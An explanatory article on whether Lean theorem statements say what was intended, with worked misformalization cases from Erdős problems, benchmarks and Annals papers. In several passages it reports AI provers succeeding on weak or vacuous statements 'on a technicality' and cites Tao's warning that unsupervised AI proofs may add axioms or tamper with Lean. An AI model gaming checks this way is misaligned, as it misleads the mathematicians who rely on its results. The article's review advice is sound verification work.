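# Checking that a formal theorem statement says what was intended

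## What a proof assistant certifies and what it leaves open

A proof assistant is software that checks mathematics written in a formal language. Users enter definitions, statements and proofs, and the software accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of a fixed logic. Lean, Isabelle, Rocq and HOL Light are among the best known. Mathematicians use them on arguments too long or delicate for a referee to check with confidence, and AI companies now use them to check proofs that their models write.

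An accepted proof establishes the formal statement it was written for. Someone still has to check that this statement is the intended theorem by comparing the formal text with the mathematics people had in mind. Most of the recent evidence on how this comparison goes wrong comes from Lean 4, the current version of Lean.

### A small theorem, read aloud

A complete Lean theorem can be as short as this:

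```lean
theorem exists_largest (S : Finset ℕ) (h : S.Nonempty) :
    ∃ m ∈ S, ∀ n ∈ S, n ≤ m :=
  ⟨S.max' h, S.max'_mem h, fun n hn => S.le_max' n hn⟩
```

The name `exists_largest` is only a label. The parentheses hold the hypotheses that S is a finite set of natural numbers and, under the label `h`, that S is not empty. The conclusion, after the colon, is that there is an m in S such that every n in S is at most m. The informal statement is the English sentence "every nonempty finite set of natural numbers has a largest element." The formal statement is everything before `:=`, together with the definitions of `Finset`, `Nonempty` and `≤`, and the definitions that those depend on.

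The last line is the formal proof. It supplies an element, a proof that the element belongs to S, and a proof that nothing in S exceeds it. All three come from Mathlib, the community-reviewed mathematical library of Lean 4, whose contributors had defined the maximum of a nonempty finite set and proved its basic properties. Lean's developers (2026) report that the library has more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors. Most formal statements use terms defined in Mathlib.

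Longer proofs are usually written with tactics, which are commands that search for the steps or assemble them. Tactics are fairly complex programs, and they have bugs. But each tactic must produce an explicit derivation, which a small separate component called the kernel checks. According to the Lean manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a faulty tactic may fail to find a proof but should not get an invalid one accepted.

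Derivations start from axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. Roughly, these are that two propositions which imply each other are equal, that one can pick an element from any nonempty type, and that a quotient identifies the elements it is meant to identify. Users can declare further axioms, and a theorem that depends on them is only as reliable as those axioms.

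Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof and closes any goal. A beginners' tutorial, overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, uses it to "prove" that 2 = 3. Lean records the placeholder as an axiom, so the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, exposes a `sorry` even in a lemma the theorem uses only indirectly. The placeholder also has a legitimate use, since unsolved problems are normally published in Lean as a statement followed by `sorry`. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), an open collection of 7,559 Lean statements hosted by Google DeepMind, presents its 1,642 open conjectures in this form.

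### Is it a theorem, and what theorem is it?

Suppose someone says that a computer file contains a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. What would it take to believe the theorem on that evidence? *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) splits this into two questions.

A machine can answer "Is it a theorem?" by checking whether the file contains a derivation in the stated formal system. Anyone who distrusts the machine can run the derivation through a second checker, ideally one simple enough for a person to read and understand in full.

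Answering "What theorem is it?" means deciding whether the formula at the end of the derivation means Fermat's Last Theorem. Pollack held that no machine can decide this, because the formula has to be compared with what the mathematician had in mind, which is informal. A program can compare two formulas, but readers have to use their own understanding to judge whether a formula matches an informal idea.

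Pollack also limited what the reader must examine to the assumptions the proof leaves outstanding, the formal statement, and every definition the statement depends on, directly or indirectly. A lemma inside the proof can have a misleading name or say something odd without doing harm, because the kernel has checked that it establishes what the proof needs. Pollack thought this examination was no harder than the corresponding part of reading an ordinary paper, where the reader also has to understand what the theorem says before believing it. Shared libraries make it easier still, because many people have already used the same definitions and had the chance to notice errors in them.

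Pollack's example was hypothetical for 29 years, until August 2026, when agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, and that humans wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote the other statements and checked one another's. By Pollack's rule, a reader who only wants to know that Fermat was right can ignore practically all of it. The proof rests on the three standard axioms, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* says that a comparison program matched the goal with the statement of the theorem already in Mathlib. But someone who wants to reuse an intermediate result, such as the special case of Mazur's theorem that the proof contains, needs to read the statement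 of that result and check that it says what was intended.

Fermat's Last Theorem is about the easiest case to check, because it mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. *Formal Conjectures* also contains a conjecture of Hartshorne in algebraic geometry, which takes four lines of Lean. Those lines use vector bundles on projective space, their rank and their splittings, and each of these notions depends on layers of further definitions. The collection has 251 files of auxiliary definitions and lemmas that Mathlib does not yet have. An expert could need a long time to answer Pollack's second question for Hartshorne's conjecture, and the shortness of the statement does not indicate how long.

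The Lean Language Reference makes the same distinction. Its section *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict checks, from the tick marks in the editor to a procedure designed for deliberately deceptive submissions. It describes each of the first three levels of checking as meaningful if the formal statement corresponds to its intended informal meaning. Even at the strictest level, it lists human error in the trusted copy of the statement as a possible source of failure.

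One part of Pollack's account needs updating, because language models can take both English and Lean as input and output a verdict on whether the two agree. These verdicts are fallible, with an error rate that has to be measured, and they don't certify anything in the sense that the kernel certifies a proof.

### The ways a statement can miss its target

A formal statement is *faithful* if it expresses the informal statement that people intended. Otherwise it is a *misformalization*, whether or not anyone can prove it. Faithfulness is different from truth. *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of systems that translate mathematics into Lean, includes false informal claims, and the faithful translation of a false claim is a false Lean statement. A system that turns such a claim into a true statement has made what the paper calls a silent correction, and anyone using Lean to find out whether the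 original claim holds gets the wrong answer.

The theorem about largest elements is simple enough to show the main kinds of mismatch. Lean accepts every version in the table as well-formed.

| Mismatch | Change to the formal statement | What it now says | Can anyone prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | `0 ∈ S` replaces `S.Nonempty` | A finite set that contains 0 has a largest element | Yes, but the proof does not cover {3, 5} |
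| Stronger | `ℝ` replaces `ℕ` | Every nonempty finite set of real numbers has a largest element | Yes, and the intended theorem follows |
| False | The hypothesis `h` is missing | Every finite set has a largest element, the empty set included | No |
| Vacuous | An extra hypothesis, `∀ n, n ∈ S` | A finite set that contains every natural number has a largest element | Yes, because there is no such set |
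| Something else | `∀ n ∈ S, ∃ m ∈ S, n ≤ m` | For each member of S, some member is at least as large | Yes: take m to be n itself |

The hypotheses of the vacuous version can never all hold, because no finite set contains every natural number. One can therefore prove any conclusion from them, including 2 = 3.

Real cases are similar to the toy ones. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) describes a problem about vector spaces over the real or complex numbers from ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate exercises in Lean. The original Lean version covered only complex vector spaces, and expert annotators later corrected it. The extreme value theorem says that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set (on the real line, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows that omitting "nonempty" makes the Lean version false,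 while swapping "there exists" and "for all" turns it into the trivial statement in the last row of the table.

Removing a hypothesis makes a statement claim more, and adding one makes it claim less. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) discusses a ProofNet exercise on a linear map T out of a space V. The exercise asks for a subspace of V that meets the null space of T only in 0 and that T maps onto its whole range. The textbook assumes that V is finite-dimensional, but the Lean version omits this condition. The theorem holds without it, although the paper describes it as required. With the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, the null space has a complement in V whatever the dimension, and any such complement satisfies the exercise. The Lean statement is an inaccurate translation, but it is true and stronger than the exercise, so a proof of it would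 prove the exercise.

The dangerous mismatches for anyone relying on a finished proof are statements that are weaker than intended, vacuous, or about something else. In all three cases, a human or machine prover can produce a proof that the kernel accepts without having proved the intended theorem. This can happen without bad intent, because a search that stops at the first accepted proof will stop at the easy one. A false statement, by contrast, can't be proved, and one that is stronger than intended but true may only be harder to prove.

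Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured both effects on the scores of AI provers. They tested two models on 20 benchmark problems with mechanically certified defects, all unprovable as written, and neither model solved any. After they corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. These numbers are small, but they indicate the direction of the effect. On ProofNet, where human correctors had repaired statements that were too weak, the repairs lowered the pass rates of the provers they tested.

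A false misformalization usually only wastes effort, but with an open problem it too can be exploited. A prover may try to settle the question either way, and if it disproves the misformalized statement, perhaps with the empty set as a counterexample, the result looks like a refutation of the conjecture.

### Why the question became pressing

*Formal Conjectures* notes that it is hard to formalize a problem correctly without also giving a formal proof. Writing the proof tests the statement, because a person who knows the informal argument and spends weeks turning it into Lean is likely to notice a missing hypothesis, or that a supposedly difficult step needs no work. This check is weaker when a machine writes the proof, and weaker still if the machine also wrote the statement and nobody has read either closely.

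In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) pointed out that by late 2025 amateurs had begun to offer Lean files as evidence for their claims, professional mathematicians who barely knew Lean were getting AI tools to translate their arguments, and the tools were becoming able to prove new results. Timothy Chow replied that the statement of a famous conjecture is easier to check. For an ordinary theorem in a preprint, he thought the average referee would find it very hard to check that the Lean theorem is the one in the paper, even with an honest and helpful author. As for the proofs themselves, Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones.

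In February 2026, the organizers of First Proof, a set of ten research problems, were about to publish their solutions, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected a wave of AI-generated proofs of uneven quality. He wrote that a Lean proof can give extremely high confidence when people use Lean properly, but may be worthless if an AI system produced it without supervision from a Lean expert. The proof may add axioms without notice or tamper with Lean's machinery. Or the formal statement may contain a subtle error that lets the claim go through "on a technicality", which Tao considered a particular risk when AI has written the statement too. Stricter software can deal with most of the first problem, but it does very little for the second, because the kernel accepts a valid proof of any formal statement, including one that doesn't say what was intended.

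To check a statement properly, a reviewer first settles what the informal theorem was meant to say, before reading any Lean. The reviewer then reads the formal statement symbol by symbol, including conventions that surprise newcomers (in Lean, 1/0 equals 0), followed by the definitions it depends on. Next, the reviewer can try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses or to disprove the statement. A suspiciously easy proof is a reason to reread the statement. Automated tools can help at this stage by translating the Lean back into English, for a person or a model to compare with the source, or by testing whether two independent formalizations imply each other. Finally, the reviewer must confirm that the statement the kernel accepted is the same one that people reviewed.

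## Settling what the informal theorem was meant to say

A formal statement can follow its source word for word and still be a misformalization, because the source may not express what its author meant. Reviewers who compare a Lean statement with its source usually assume that it does, and mostly they are right. But printed theorems and open problems sometimes leave out conditions or pick up errors when later papers repeat them, and occasionally the question as written is one its author can't have wanted answered.

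*Formal Conjectures* sorts misformalizations into three levels. At the translation level, the informal statement is accurate and explicit, and the formalizer made the mistake. At the underspecified level, the informal statement is accurate but lacks detail. At the source level, the informal statement itself is not as intended. The project divided the 291 cases it had fixed into six categories:

| Level | Category | What went wrong | Fixed cases |
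|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean parsed the text differently from the formalizer, for instance because of a misplaced bracket | 9 |
| Translation | Semantic | The formalizer overlooked how Lean represents something, for instance that its natural numbers include 0 | 103 |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The formalizer used a wrong quantifier or connective, or dropped a stated hypothesis | 140 |
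| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | The source relied on a convention that experts know | 23 |
| Source | Reporting | The statement changed as later texts repeated it | 15 |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a genuine mathematical error | 1 |

Translation accounts for 252 of the 291 cases, or 87%. The other 39 began with the informal text, so more care with Lean would not have prevented them. Their true share may be higher, because the table includes only errors that somebody noticed, and a reviewer who only compares the two texts will find nothing wrong if both omit the same condition. The total also depends on who counts. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports 511 merged fixes in the same repository by 2 October 2026, but does not categorise them.

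### Conditions that go without saying

Problem 58 on a list of open problems by the mathematician Ben Green concerns two sets A and B of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The problem is whether some sum of a member of A and a member of B must be composite. The first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards, so a counterexample at N = 1 was enough to make the answer no. If A = B = {1}, both sets are large enough, since 1^0.49 = 1, but the only sum is 2, which is prime.

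Green's question is about large N. People who work on such problems add "for sufficiently large N" without thinking, and the source does not say it. The repair changes one quantifier:

```lean
-- before
∀ᵉ (N ≥ (1 : ℕ)) (A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N) (B ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N), ...
-- after
∀ᶠ (N : ℕ) in Filter.atTop, ∀ᵉ (A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N) (B ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N), ...
```

The new first line means "for all N from some point on".

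According to *Formal Conjectures*, attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978 showed that its original wording lacked several hypotheses. The problem is listed on the Erdős Problems website, Thomas Bloom's catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős. Let f be a polynomial of degree k that has integer coefficients and does not factor. The original wording asked whether f(n) is (k−2)-power-free for infinitely many n, meaning that no (k−2)-th power greater than 1 divides it. The refined question requires that k is greater than 3, that k is not a power of two, and that for every prime p there is some n for which p^(k−2) does not divide f(n).

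The last condition is there because one number may divide every value of a polynomial. Consider

f(n) = n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4) + 8.

It has degree 5 and is irreducible, even modulo 3. Among any five consecutive integers, at least two are even and one of those is a multiple of 4, so 8 divides their product and therefore f(n) for every n. Since 8 = 2³ and k − 2 = 3, no value of f is 3-power-free. Without the last condition, this polynomial alone would show that the answer to the question is no.

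Such a condition is easy to get slightly wrong. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978* is the Lean file for this question. In a copy from May 2026, that hypothesis has the exponent k−1 where the refined wording has k−2. The polynomial above meets every hypothesis in that copy, because f(0) = 8 and no fourth power of a prime divides 8. It is therefore a counterexample to the Lean statement, although the refined English wording excludes it.

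Some conditions are in the source but far from the theorem. At the start of *Arithmetical Properties of Polynomials* (1953), Erdős assumes for the whole paper that the coefficients of f have highest common factor 1 and that the leading coefficient is positive. Anyone who copies only a theorem from a later page loses both assumptions. This does little harm here, because Lean's notion of an irreducible integer polynomial already excludes a common factor, and changing the sign of f does not change which powers divide its values. But a formalizer has to know about the assumptions to judge whether leaving them out matters.

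### Changed in the retelling, or wrong from the start

Erdős Problem 918 is about colouring infinite graphs. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to give neighbouring vertices different colours, and ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the three smallest infinite sizes. The question is whether there is a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every subgraph with ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number at most ℵ₀. Erdős and András Hajnal posed it that way in 1968. When Erdős repeated it in 1969, he wrote "ℵ₀" instead of "at most ℵ₀".

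With that change the answer is trivially no, because deleting all the edges between ℵ₁ chosen vertices leaves a subgraph that needs only one colour. The 1968 paper, unlike the 1969 one, uses induced subgraphs, which must keep every edge between the chosen vertices. The answer to the altered version is still no. If ℵ₀ colours suffice for some set of ℵ₁ vertices, at least one colour covers ℵ₁ of them. No two of those are neighbours, so the induced subgraph on them needs only one colour. An internal draft of *Formal Conjectures* contained the altered version. A commenter on the website found a trivial solution for ordinary subgraphs, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's automated prover, found one for induced subgraphs. The correct wording was established only after these solutions were found.

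It is not always clear whether an informal statement omits a convention or misreports the problem. For Erdős Problem 128, the website used the word "subgraph", but the problem is trivial unless it is restricted to induced subgraphs. The project classed this as an implicit convention, but notes that Erdős wrote "induced subgraph" in 1993, so it could just as well be a reporting error.

Consulting the original does not help if the original has the flaw. The only mathematical error in the table is Erdős Problem 728. In *On the Prime Factors of (2n choose n)*, Erdős, Graham and colleagues (1975) recall that if a!·b! divides n!, then a + b is less than n + c log n for some fixed constant c. They then add a factor and ask whether a!·b! can divide n!·(a+b−n)! when a and b both exceed εn and a + b exceeds n + c log n.

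It can, trivially, by setting a = b = n. Then a + b − n is also n, both products are n!·n!, and all the conditions hold for ε below 1 and n large enough. The intended problem was presumably harder, but no condition was written down to exclude this case. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, the repaired Lean file, excludes it by requiring the gap a + b − n to lie between C log n and C′ log n, for any constants with 0 < C < C′. It also takes ε to be small, because if ε is above ½ and a + b is close to n, a and b cannot both exceed εn for large n.

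The ambiguity mattered in January 2026, when the problem became a test of what AI systems could do. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes what happened. On 4 January, Kevin Barreto announced a proof of one version of the question, which Harmonic's prover Aristotle had written in Lean from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Participants in the website's forum decided by discussion, without Lean, which version Erdős had intended, and agreed that the proof was only a partial result. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument extended to that version. It did, and Aristotle produced a second formal proof on 6 January.

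For every ε between 0 and ½, the final theorem gives infinitely many examples in which the gap lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, for any chosen 0 < C₁ < C₂. In these examples a and b are also at most (1−ε)n, which is another way to exclude a = n. Extra restrictions on the examples make an existence theorem stronger, so for these ε the result answers both the question as printed in 1975 and the repaired version.

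### The same gaps in a leading journal

Slips occur in the statements of refereed theorems as well as in old problem lists. Browning and colleagues formalized the main results of 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals in pure mathematics, and list ten slips in the published statements, in nine of the papers. They describe essentially all of them as trivial, and most are edge cases.

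Theorem 2.25 in a paper by Petter Brändén and June Huh relates a set of degree-d polynomials in n variables to a more restricted set. The paper allows n = 0, but when n = 0 and d = 2, the restricted set is empty because its members would require a 0×0 matrix with a positive eigenvalue. The larger set still contains the zero polynomial, so the theorem fails. A theorem by Keith Frankston and colleagues concerns a family of sets F with an associated whole number ℓ(F), and bounds a threshold probability by an expression with the factor log ℓ(F). If ℓ(F) = 1, the logarithm is 0 while the probability is positive, so the theorem holds only if ℓ(F) ≥ 2, a condition the paper does not state. A theorem of Manjul Bhargava on random polynomials of degree n is false for n = 2. Another, by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao, holds only if its set A is nonempty.

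Mathematicians would not think less of these papers, because human readers skip the degenerate cases and the proofs are fine for the others. In Lean, though, a universal statement is false if it fails in even one degenerate case.

Unstated conventions are harder to repair than edge cases, because the checker may have to know the field to see that there is a choice. Alex Cohen's theorem on fractal uncertainty concerns two sets X and Y that he intended to be measurable, meaning roughly that they have a well-defined volume. Analysts rarely state this condition, but sets in Lean can be non-measurable, so the formal statement has to include it. Browning and colleagues also mention the Fourier transform, which may be given by an explicit formula for functions or defined more generally for distributions.

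Their other example is the word "solution" in a theorem about a differential equation. A classical solution has all the derivatives that appear in the equation. A weak solution only has to satisfy an averaged form of the equation, and may have corners or jumps. In the usual setting, every classical solution is also a weak one, so "a solution exists" is a stronger claim about classical solutions, while "there is at most one solution" is a stronger claim about weak ones. A formalizer therefore cannot safely use the same definition for every theorem.

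### Choosing a repair

The checker should read more of the source before making any choice. In one of the *Annals* papers, on families of singularities, Theorem 1.1 lacks a condition that appears in both the abstract and Corollary 1.3. In another, Alexander Smith defines a constant using "least real number" where no least one exists. A different paper by Smith and two coauthors defines the same constant in a way that is consistent with "greatest".

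If the text doesn't make the intended statement clear, it is best to ask the author. Browning and colleagues did this, and they thank twelve mathematicians for answering. When they found an implicit hypothesis, they asked the original authors to confirm that adding it changed neither the meaning of the intended result nor its correctness. Nobody can ask Erdős, who died in 1996, so the forum's consensus was used instead for Problem 728. That consensus is good evidence of what number theorists find interesting, but weaker evidence of what Erdős and his three coauthors meant in 1975.

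A second option is to formalize several readings. *Formal Conjectures* encourages this for ambiguous claims, and the official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem does something similar by listing four alternatives, two of which allow an external force. Nobody has to guess which reading was intended, and anyone who claims a proof has to say which version it proves. The disadvantage is that the easiest reading will probably be settled first, and people may then announce that the problem is solved. Each version also needs its own review.

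The checker can also choose one reading, add the missing hypothesis, and record the addition next to the statement. Google DeepMind's file for Problem 728 warns that the website displayed a simpler, trivial version, and its *Erdős Problem 918* cites both the 1968 and the 1969 paper. This approach takes the least work, gives provers a single target, and lets readers who disagree see where they do. Leaving the hypothesis unrecorded is much worse, because later readers can't tell a deliberate repair from a mistake. Where possible, the checker should also report the correction to the source. The maintainer of the Erdős Problems website regularly adjusts the wording in response to such reports.

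A repair can turn a statement into a different theorem. If the theorem has a proof, the proof is a good guide to which conditions to add. Jinyoung Park and Huy Tuan Pham do not state that a certain expected value is positive and finite, but the last step of their argument uses this, so adding the condition only makes explicit what they proved. An open problem has no proof, so the checker has to look at the cases that the new hypothesis excludes. Excluding N = 1 from Green's problem, for example, removes nothing important.

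In January 2026, according to the mirror site primereboot, the website's statement of Problem 978 also included the question of whether n⁴ + 2 is squarefree (that is, 2-power-free) for infinitely many n. The refined wording excludes polynomials whose degree k is a power of two, so it excludes this example, and the Lean file has to state it separately. The exclusion makes sense for the related question about (k−1)-power-free values, where a fixed divisor can rule out such values only when k is a power of two. For (k−2)-power-free values, the exclusion is unnecessary once the condition on primes is present, and n⁴ + 2 meets that condition because its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 3. A proof of the refined statement would therefore leave part of the original question open.

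The intended meaning of Problem 728 remains in doubt even after the proof. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) calls the original statement ambiguous and records the result as an affirmative answer to a strengthened formulation, which people take to capture the intended question. Sothanaphan describes the problem as a question about how large the gap a + b − n can be. On that reading, a gap of order log n is only a first answer, and Tao noticed that the same argument allows far larger gaps, up to exp(c√(log n)) for some small constant c. It is fair to call the version the forum agreed on "solved", as long as the claim specifies that version.

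## Reading the formal statement symbol by symbol

Once reviewers know which theorem the author intended, the safest way for them to read the Lean text is slowly and literally. They can list every variable with its type, then every hypothesis, then the quantifiers in order with the scope of each, and finally the conclusion. The next step is to write each item in plain English, without correcting it, and compare the result with the source clause by clause. Reviewers have to compare in both directions, because the Lean may add an assumption or omit part of the source. For example, a problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and for the cases of equality, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues show that a widely copied Lean version contains only the inequality.

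They also discuss a problem from FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems. It concerns a sequence in which, for every positive integer n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ.

```lean
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by
  sorry
```

| Lean | Plain English | Source |
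|---|---|---|
| `(a : ℕ → ℕ)` | a gives a natural number for each natural number, including 0 | A sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … |
| `ha : ∀ n, …` | For every natural number n, including 0, the terms a_d over the divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ | The same, but for positive n |
| `∀ n, n ∣ a n` | Every natural number n, including 0, divides aₙ | The same, but for positive n |

The 0 in the second row makes the statement vacuous. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 to be empty, so at n = 0 the hypothesis requires 0 = 1, which no sequence satisfies. The hypothesis and the conclusion both need the condition `0 < n`. If only the hypothesis had it, the conclusion would still claim that 0 divides a₀, which holds only if a₀ = 0, and nothing would determine a₀.

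Types have to be read just as literally. One olympiad problem is to prove that, for any 997 different points in the plane, the midpoints of all pairs include at least 1,991 different points. A Lean version declared the points as `points : Fin 997 → ℝ × ℝ`, a function that can give the same point more than once. If all 997 points coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the Lean statement was false until its maintainers required the points to be distinct.

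### Variables from outside the theorem

Before the colon, round brackets hold variables and hypotheses that a user of the theorem normally supplies. Curly brackets hold those that Lean infers, and square brackets hold structure, as in `[Group G]`, which makes G a group. The type of bracket affects how people use the theorem but not what it claims. In all three cases, the reader should put "for every" in front of the variable.

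This matters for a problem in ProverBench, another Lean collection. The source gives the general solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u stands for y − 2x. (The source mistakenly swaps x and u.) The Lean version lists x, y, u and n before the colon but never mentions y − 2x. It therefore claims that whenever x and y solve the first equation, the second holds for every u and every n, which is impossible because (2 + √3)ⁿ changes with n. Listing the variables shows that nothing relates u to x and y. It also shows any variable that the rest of the statement never uses, which often results from careless copying.

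Some variables come from elsewhere in the file. Call a vertex or a set of edges of a graph critical if deleting it lowers the chromatic number. Erdős Problem 944 asks whether, for every k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, there is a graph with chromatic number k in which every vertex is critical but every critical set of edges has more than r members. *Formal Conjectures* shows the central line of the Lean statement before and after its repair:

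```lean
-- before
∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (G : SimpleGraph V), G.IsErdos944 k r
-- after
∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (V : Type u) (G : SimpleGraph V), G.IsErdos944 k r
```

In the first version, the vertex set V came from a `variable` declaration earlier in the file. Lean puts such a variable at the front of every theorem that mentions it, so this statement fixed V first and then required suitable graphs on V for every k. No finite V works, because the chromatic number cannot exceed the number of vertices. No infinite V works either, because de Bruijn and Erdős proved that a graph with finite chromatic number k has a finite subgraph that needs k colours, and a vertex outside that subgraph is not critical. The repaired version introduces V after k and r, so the vertex set can depend on them. Erdős Problem 274, on covering a group with cosets of different sizes, needed a similar repair. Its Lean version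 took the group as given, but the question was whether a suitable group exists.

When the option `autoImplicit` is on, Lean may also treat an undeclared name as a new variable instead of reporting an error. If a formalizer types m for n in a hypothesis, the file may still compile, but the hypothesis then restricts an unrelated m instead of n. *Documenting lean pitfalls* (Voss, 2025) lists the option among common traps, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning it off. Turning it off does not help if both names are declared. For example, a Lean version of Erdős Problem 480 had m ≠ 0 where it needed n ≠ 0.

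The command `#check @erdos_944` displays the theorem with all its variables, including those from earlier declarations. Reviewers should read that version as well as the text in the file.

### How far quantifiers and brackets reach

A variable can depend only on variables introduced before it. In the usual definition of a limit, "for every ε > 0 there is a δ" allows a different δ for each ε. Reversing the order would require a single δ to work for every ε.

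The connective after a quantifier is just as important. A perfect number is one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, and nobody knows whether an odd one exists. Compare two attempts to state that one does:

```lean
∃ n : ℕ, Odd n ∧ n.Perfect   -- some number is odd and perfect
∃ n : ℕ, Odd n → n.Perfect   -- some number is perfect if it is odd
```

The statement `∃ n, Odd n → Nat.Perfect n` is trivial to prove because 2 is not odd, so the implication holds for n = 2 whether or not 2 is perfect. Any statement of the form ∃x (P → Q) follows from a single x for which P is false, so "and" is usually the intended connective after "there exists". After "for every", the arrow is usually correct, since `∀ n, Odd n ∧ …` claims, among other things, that every number is odd. Lean's shorthand expands to the correct connective in both cases, using "and" for `∃ n > 0, …` and the arrow for `∀ n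 > 0, …`.

A quantifier's scope extends as far to the right as the surrounding brackets allow. *Formal Conjectures* used to write a yes-or-no question P as `P ↔ answer(sorry)`, and solvers replaced the placeholder with True or False. Without brackets around P, the answer "no" to an existence question becomes `∃ n, Q n ↔ False`, which means only that Q fails for some n, not for every n as intended. The project has since changed the format, partly to avoid such scope errors.

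In Lean, a sum ends before a following `+`, so `∑ i ∈ s, i + 1` means the sum of all i in s, plus a single 1. Adding 1 to every term requires parentheses, as in `∑ i ∈ s, (i + 1)`.

Erdős Problem 1054 shows how much one bracket can change. It concerns the running totals from adding the divisors of a whole number m in increasing order. For m = 6, the totals are 1, 3, 6 and 12. The function f(n) is the smallest m that has n among its totals. One part of the problem is whether the limsup of f(n)/n is infinite, that is, whether these ratios are unbounded.

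```lean
-- before
atTop.limsup (fun n ↦ (f n : EReal) / n = ⊤)
-- after
atTop.limsup (fun n ↦ (f n : EReal) / n) = ⊤
```

`EReal` is the type of real numbers together with ∞ and −∞, and ⊤ is ∞. In the first version the closing bracket comes after `= ⊤`, so Lean takes the limsup of the claims "f(n)/n = ∞", one for each n. Lean accepts this without an error because it orders truth values, with False below True, and can take the limsup of a sequence of them. The result is True exactly when infinitely many of the claims are true. The question in the faulty version is therefore whether f(n)/n is infinite for infinitely many n. The answer is trivially no, because f(n) is a whole number and so f(n)/n is never infinite.

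To catch this error, a reader has to check the type of object each operation applies to. Here `limsup` should apply to a sequence of numbers. The setting `set_option pp.parens true` also helps by making Lean display brackets it normally leaves out.

### Numbers that change type

In Lean, the natural number 3, the integer 3 and the real number 3 are different objects. A conversion from one type to another is called a coercion. Lean inserts most coercions automatically and displays them as a small upward arrow. With natural numbers a = 2 and b = 3, `↑a - ↑b` converts both to integers and then subtracts, which gives −1. `↑(a - b)` subtracts first, as natural numbers, and gives 0, because Lean returns 0 when a natural-number subtraction would go below 0. The function `Int.toNat`, which converts integers to natural numbers, turns every negative integer into 0.

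The type of a number in a Lean statement can depend on the surrounding code. In an example from *Natural numbers*, a chapter of Lean's documentation, `5 - 10` gives 0, but `3 - 5` gives −2 inside a function that expects an integer. The type also affects division. *Formal Conjectures* points out that if a problem has the form `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry` and the solver may fill in the answer, both 0 and 1 can be correct. If the answer is a natural number, Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0, but if it is rational, Lean calculates with fractions. The project therefore declares the type of the answer in advance. Lean may also read the exponent 3/2 in n^(3/2) as the natural number 1, a problem Terence Tao has come across.

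In another FormalMath problem, truncated subtraction reverses the intended inclusion between two sets. M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive integers a and b. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M and also the number 1, which comes from b = 2. The intended result is therefore that M is a proper subset of N. The Lean version makes the same claim over the natural numbers, where b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3. All three values give 5, so N contains neither 1 nor 2. M still contains 2, and N is a proper subset of M. The statement would have been correct if the formalizer had used integers throughout.

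### Operations that always return a value

Truncated subtraction is one example of a general convention. A function in Lean returns a value for every input of the right type. Division of real numbers allows 0 as the divisor, so 1/0 must have a value, and the library defines it as 0. Such an arbitrary result is called a *default value*.

Proof assistants can handle division by zero in other ways. Mulligan (2015), in *618: Adventures in Formalization 4*, explained that division in the proof assistant Agda requires a proof that the denominator is not zero, which Agda tries to infer. Lean users can do something similar, but it is laborious. To write 1/((2/3) + (4/5)), they have to prove inside the expression that the sum in the denominator is not zero. Another design adds an "undefined" truth value to the logic. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*,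 objects that even x = x is then defined only if x is, and that mathematicians would have to give up classical logic.

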